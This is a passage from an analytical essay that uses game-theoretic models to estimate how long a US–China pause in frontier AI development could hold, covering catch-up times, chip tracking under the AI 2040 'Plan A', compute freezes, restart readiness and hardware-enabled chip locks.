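| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and each verifies it | 25.5 |
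| The leader would win 55 per cent of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |
| The two are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The two are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never holds |

The figure for cheaper monitoring comes from a 36-month pause. By month 31.8, the scheduled restart would come before a cheat could catch up. Matched safety research makes the pause safer, which raises C and makes cheating less attractive, but it doesn't change the follower's catch-up time.

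Each month the leader needs to restart its programme shortens the agreement by about four months. The American test programme in 1961 suggests that restarting could in practice take much longer than one or two months.

Near-equal rivals have the least time. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. The two could start an agreement only if monitoring were cheaper. At half the cost, the required window falls to 3.45 months, which is short enough.

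Epoch AI's estimates put China between these cases, about seven months behind the United States and with roughly a fifth of American compute. If the follower learns nothing from the leader, Gan's formula gives a catch-up time of 9.6 months at the start of a pause, and the agreement stops holding in about month 7. This is only a rough indication, because learning from American work would shorten the catch-up time and the compute data are incomplete.

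### What the dates rest on

Gan does not present these dates as forecasts. The payoffs and the costs of monitoring are chosen for illustration, while the six-month lag, the 12-month catch-up time and the speed of progress come from the AI Futures Project's judgements. Testing that group's own plan this way therefore partly checks whether the plan is consistent with those judgements.

As in the simpler repeated game, mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when monitoring falls between the two bounds. The model therefore shows when a pause could hold, but not how two distrustful governments would come to expect it to hold. It also treats each period between reviews as a separate game. Linking the periods would probably make a pause easier to sustain, because a government that cheated would also lose the benefits of cooperation in later rounds. But the model leaves out false alarms and secret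 evidence, which would make an agreement harder to keep.

The game's result also depends on the assumption that the leader has lost its position once the follower passes the leader's frozen frontier. Yet in the calibration, a follower that cheated through the whole 36-month pause would still reach the final milestone, AI that outperforms top human experts in every field, after the leader. If reaching that milestone first is what counts, the follower's breakout would not be decisive.

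Governments that fear catastrophe have more reason to pause, but if they fear it too much, their threats to restart are not credible. The payoffs assume a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race, but the model of AI progress behind them gives 80 per cent. A government that believed the higher figure would gain too little from restarting to carry out its threat, because it would win back control worth only 0.4, after allowing for the risk, at an extra development cost of 0.6. Safety research during the pause makes a race more survivable, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, and the agreement then holds until month 10.4. In a milder version with a 28 per cent risk, the threat is credible at once, but the two countries gain so little by pausing that the agreement holds for only a few days. On these numbers, a pause lasts longest between governments that are worried about AI but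 would still race if they had to.

In the simulations, the effect of a pause depends heavily on whether the first country to reach the final milestone is assumed to end the danger for both. Under that assumption, a mutual pause of 24 months cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 80 per cent to 7 per cent. If the other country's programme instead stays dangerous until it finishes as well, the chance after the same pause is 79 per cent.

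### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) recommends Plan A, which includes a five-year pause from 2035, but does not predict that it will happen. In its scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the two governments did nothing. During the pause, both countries use their existing AI systems for safety research and many other purposes. At 60 months, the pause is longer than the agreement lasts in any row of the table above.

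The comparison is unfair to Plan A in one respect. Gan's follower cheats with all its normal research capacity, which keeps growing, and Plan A tries to prevent this. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario but speaks only for himself, describes how the two governments would take joint control of new chips, which only a few companies can make. They would trace existing chips through sales records and large data centres' electricity use, then move the chips to sites that both can audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a government training AI in secret on the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

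A rough calculation with Gan's formulas gives a similar answer. Suppose two equal countries pause, one of them hides some of its chips, and a decisive breakout needs as much progress as a full-speed programme would make in its first 12 months. Because that programme would be accelerating, this amounts to about 17.3 months of work at its starting speed. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so 1.5 per cent of the chips gives 12 per cent of the speed, and the secret programme needs about 141 months. The last column of the table supposes that better algorithms triple the useful work of each hidden chip every year, which is the slowest rate in Barnett's range:

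| Share of chips hidden | Years to a decisive breakout, same algorithms | Years, if algorithms triple the work per chip each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 11.8 | 3.7 |
| 5% | 6.5 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 4.6 | 2.3 |

A five-year pause could survive inspectors missing several times as many chips as the AI Futures Project expects if algorithms stayed fixed, but if algorithms kept improving, it would fail even if inspectors missed only 1.5 per cent. Plan A therefore depends more on keeping new methods away from a secret project than on finding the last few thousand chips. This is a difficulty because Plan A also calls for researchers to work in the open. The calculation also favours the plan by assuming that research is done as it is today. Plan A pauses at the level of top human experts, and a secret project with copies of such systems could have them do the research.

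Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that delay is dangerous for two reasons. Chips and algorithms may improve until a dangerous system needs only the hardware of a university laboratory, at which point no agreement between states that distrust each other can work. The deal could also collapse for unrelated reasons, as New START did over Ukraine. The blog therefore argues that the two governments should finish what they need to do within a decade or two.

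#### If the pause ends badly

The most serious problem for Plan A may be the chips that everyone knows about. If compute doubled every six months throughout a five-year pause, each country would finish with about a thousand times as much as it had at the start. Factories and power grids might not be able to support that rate, but Plan A does expect very fast growth. Under Gan's assumptions, progress that would take 18 months at the start of the pause would take about one month at the end. If the agreement collapsed in a crisis, both governments would know that the race could be over within weeks, and neither would have time to ask what the other was doing. This is close to the nervous situation that Schelling described.

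The plan would try to deter cheating by putting Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where each country could attack the other's. The scenario calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that nuclear deterrence works because some weapons would survive a first strike, while these data centres could not. A government that feared losing its data centres might seize or destroy the other side's first, or do so after a false alarm. His objection seems right for a sudden crisis. In a slow dispute, the arrangement might still discourage cheating, since the country that broke the agreement would expect to lose its data centres.

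It is also unclear how the pause is supposed to end. The post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan is only half a deal because it gives much detail on making compute visible but no procedure for making decisions. The two governments would have to agree repeatedly on how fast to raise the limits and when to lift them, and each would know that the other might withdraw.

In Astral Codex Ten's account, the final step, around 2040, is to hand control of matters such as nuclear weapons to AI systems that everyone trusts, while human governments keep control of ordinary policy. If this worked, the agreement would no longer have to enforce itself, because the two countries would have built the enforcer they lack today. But they would have to agree that the systems were trustworthy just when the prospect of superintelligence made restarting development most tempting.

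### Freezing the number of chips

Growing compute shortens the time needed to catch up, so the most direct remedy is to stop the growth. On Epoch AI's figures for China, catching up would take 9.6 months at the start of a pause, and less time later if both countries keep adding chips. If both froze their stocks on the first day, it would take about 12.9 months, whether it began then or two or five years later. A limit on the scale of training, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, would not keep this time from shrinking if chip stocks still grew.

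It would be hard to persuade the two countries to accept a freeze. Chips also serve ordinary customers, so both economies would lose growth. A freeze would also lock in the American advantage in compute, which would give China the stronger reason to cheat. Limits that let China partly catch up would be fairer, but they would bring the two countries closer to equal, leaving each less time to respond.

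Closing the chip factories altogether would also go too far, because without a legal AI industry, a secret cluster of 100,000 chips might be the strongest in the world. Under Plan A, the same cluster would be tiny compared with the legal AI industry of either country.

### Keeping both sides ready to restart

Advocates of virtual arsenals would suggest the opposite remedy. If a month's delay in restarting shortens an agreement by four months, both governments should stay ready to restart by funding research teams, working code and clusters that can switch to training at short notice. But this readiness would also let either country break the agreement quickly.

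Large declared clusters under inspection help the victim of cheating much more than the cheat, because a cheat needs hidden chips while a victim can respond in the open. Inspectors would notice at once if either side switched the clusters to training, so a government could not use them for a secret breakout. It could still expel the inspectors and race openly, but its rival would then restart within days. The early start would be worth little if the two had similar amounts of compute, but far more if one had five times as much as the other. Balanced readiness, the condition that interested Perkovich and Acton, is therefore least likely while the American lead in chips is large.

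Staff are harder to keep in reserve than chips. Safety research, which every version of the pause allows, would employ some of the same people and keep their skills fresh. It would also make it harder for inspectors to tell which teams had switched to forbidden work.

### Locks built into the chips

A government could also promise to hold back and then make the promise difficult to break. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) studies proposed AI chips that carry a second, tamper-resistant processor. This processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing, or block forbidden work. Such chips would allow two kinds of agreement. Under a verification agreement, the chips would report how they were used, and governments would decide whether to comply. Under a ruleset agreement, the chips would enforce the rules themselves,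 and changing the rules would require signatures from all the main governments.

To compare the two, Aarne and Petrie use a simple model in which keeping the agreement is worth 1 and losing the race, like a catastrophe, is worth nothing. Winning is worth V, a race ends in catastrophe with probability P, and the first side to break the agreement wins with probability q. Neither side gains by breaking it if

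V × (1 − P) × q < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk is 10 per cent, the agreement is stable as long as the first to break it has less than a 74 per cent chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, that limit falls to 56 per cent, only slightly better than even. Above a certain level of risk, breaking the agreement is never worthwhile. The paper gives that level as 1/V, where V is the value of winning, but its own inequality gives 1 − 1/V. When V is 1.5, the level is therefore 33 per cent rather than 67, so the error makes the paper's case look weaker than it is. However, the paper acknowledges that most states would rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, which makes breaking the agreement somewhat more tempting than the model allows.

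By this reasoning, the better agreement is the one that least increases the first defector's chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie conclude that plain verification would probably be more stable than locks, even though locks stop a government from changing course overnight. Under verification, a victim that detects a breach can redirect all its chips at once, so q stays close to one half. Under a ruleset enforced by locks, a government that had secretly found a way around them could race while its victim's chips were still locked. In terms of Gan's model, the locks add to the victim's delay in restarting, and even a two-month delay cuts the life of the agreement from 18.9 months to 10.9.

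If an agreement that relies on verification fails, both countries would still hold vast amounts of unrestricted compute, and they could turn all of it to forbidden work on the same day. A ruleset would slow that collapse, because governments would have to build new chips or break the locks one machine at a time. Aarne and Petrie think a ruleset would be safer if a breach could become decisive within hours, before anyone could respond, but they consider this implausible at present. After a five-year pause with compute still growing, the calculations above give weeks rather than hours, which is still short enough that Aarne and Petrie's preference for verification might not hold for a pause as long as Plan A's.

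A flaw in the locks could be worse than having no locks. A government that discovered a flaw affecting every chip could unlock its own chips and then refuse to sign the update that would unlock its rival's. One possible compromise is a lock that each government could open on its own chips at any time, but only by sending a signal that the other would receive immediately. This would slow a secret breakout but not an open response to one. Both governments would still have to trust the hardware that sent the signal. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each supply one of two processors on every chip, and the chip would shut down if the two disagreed.
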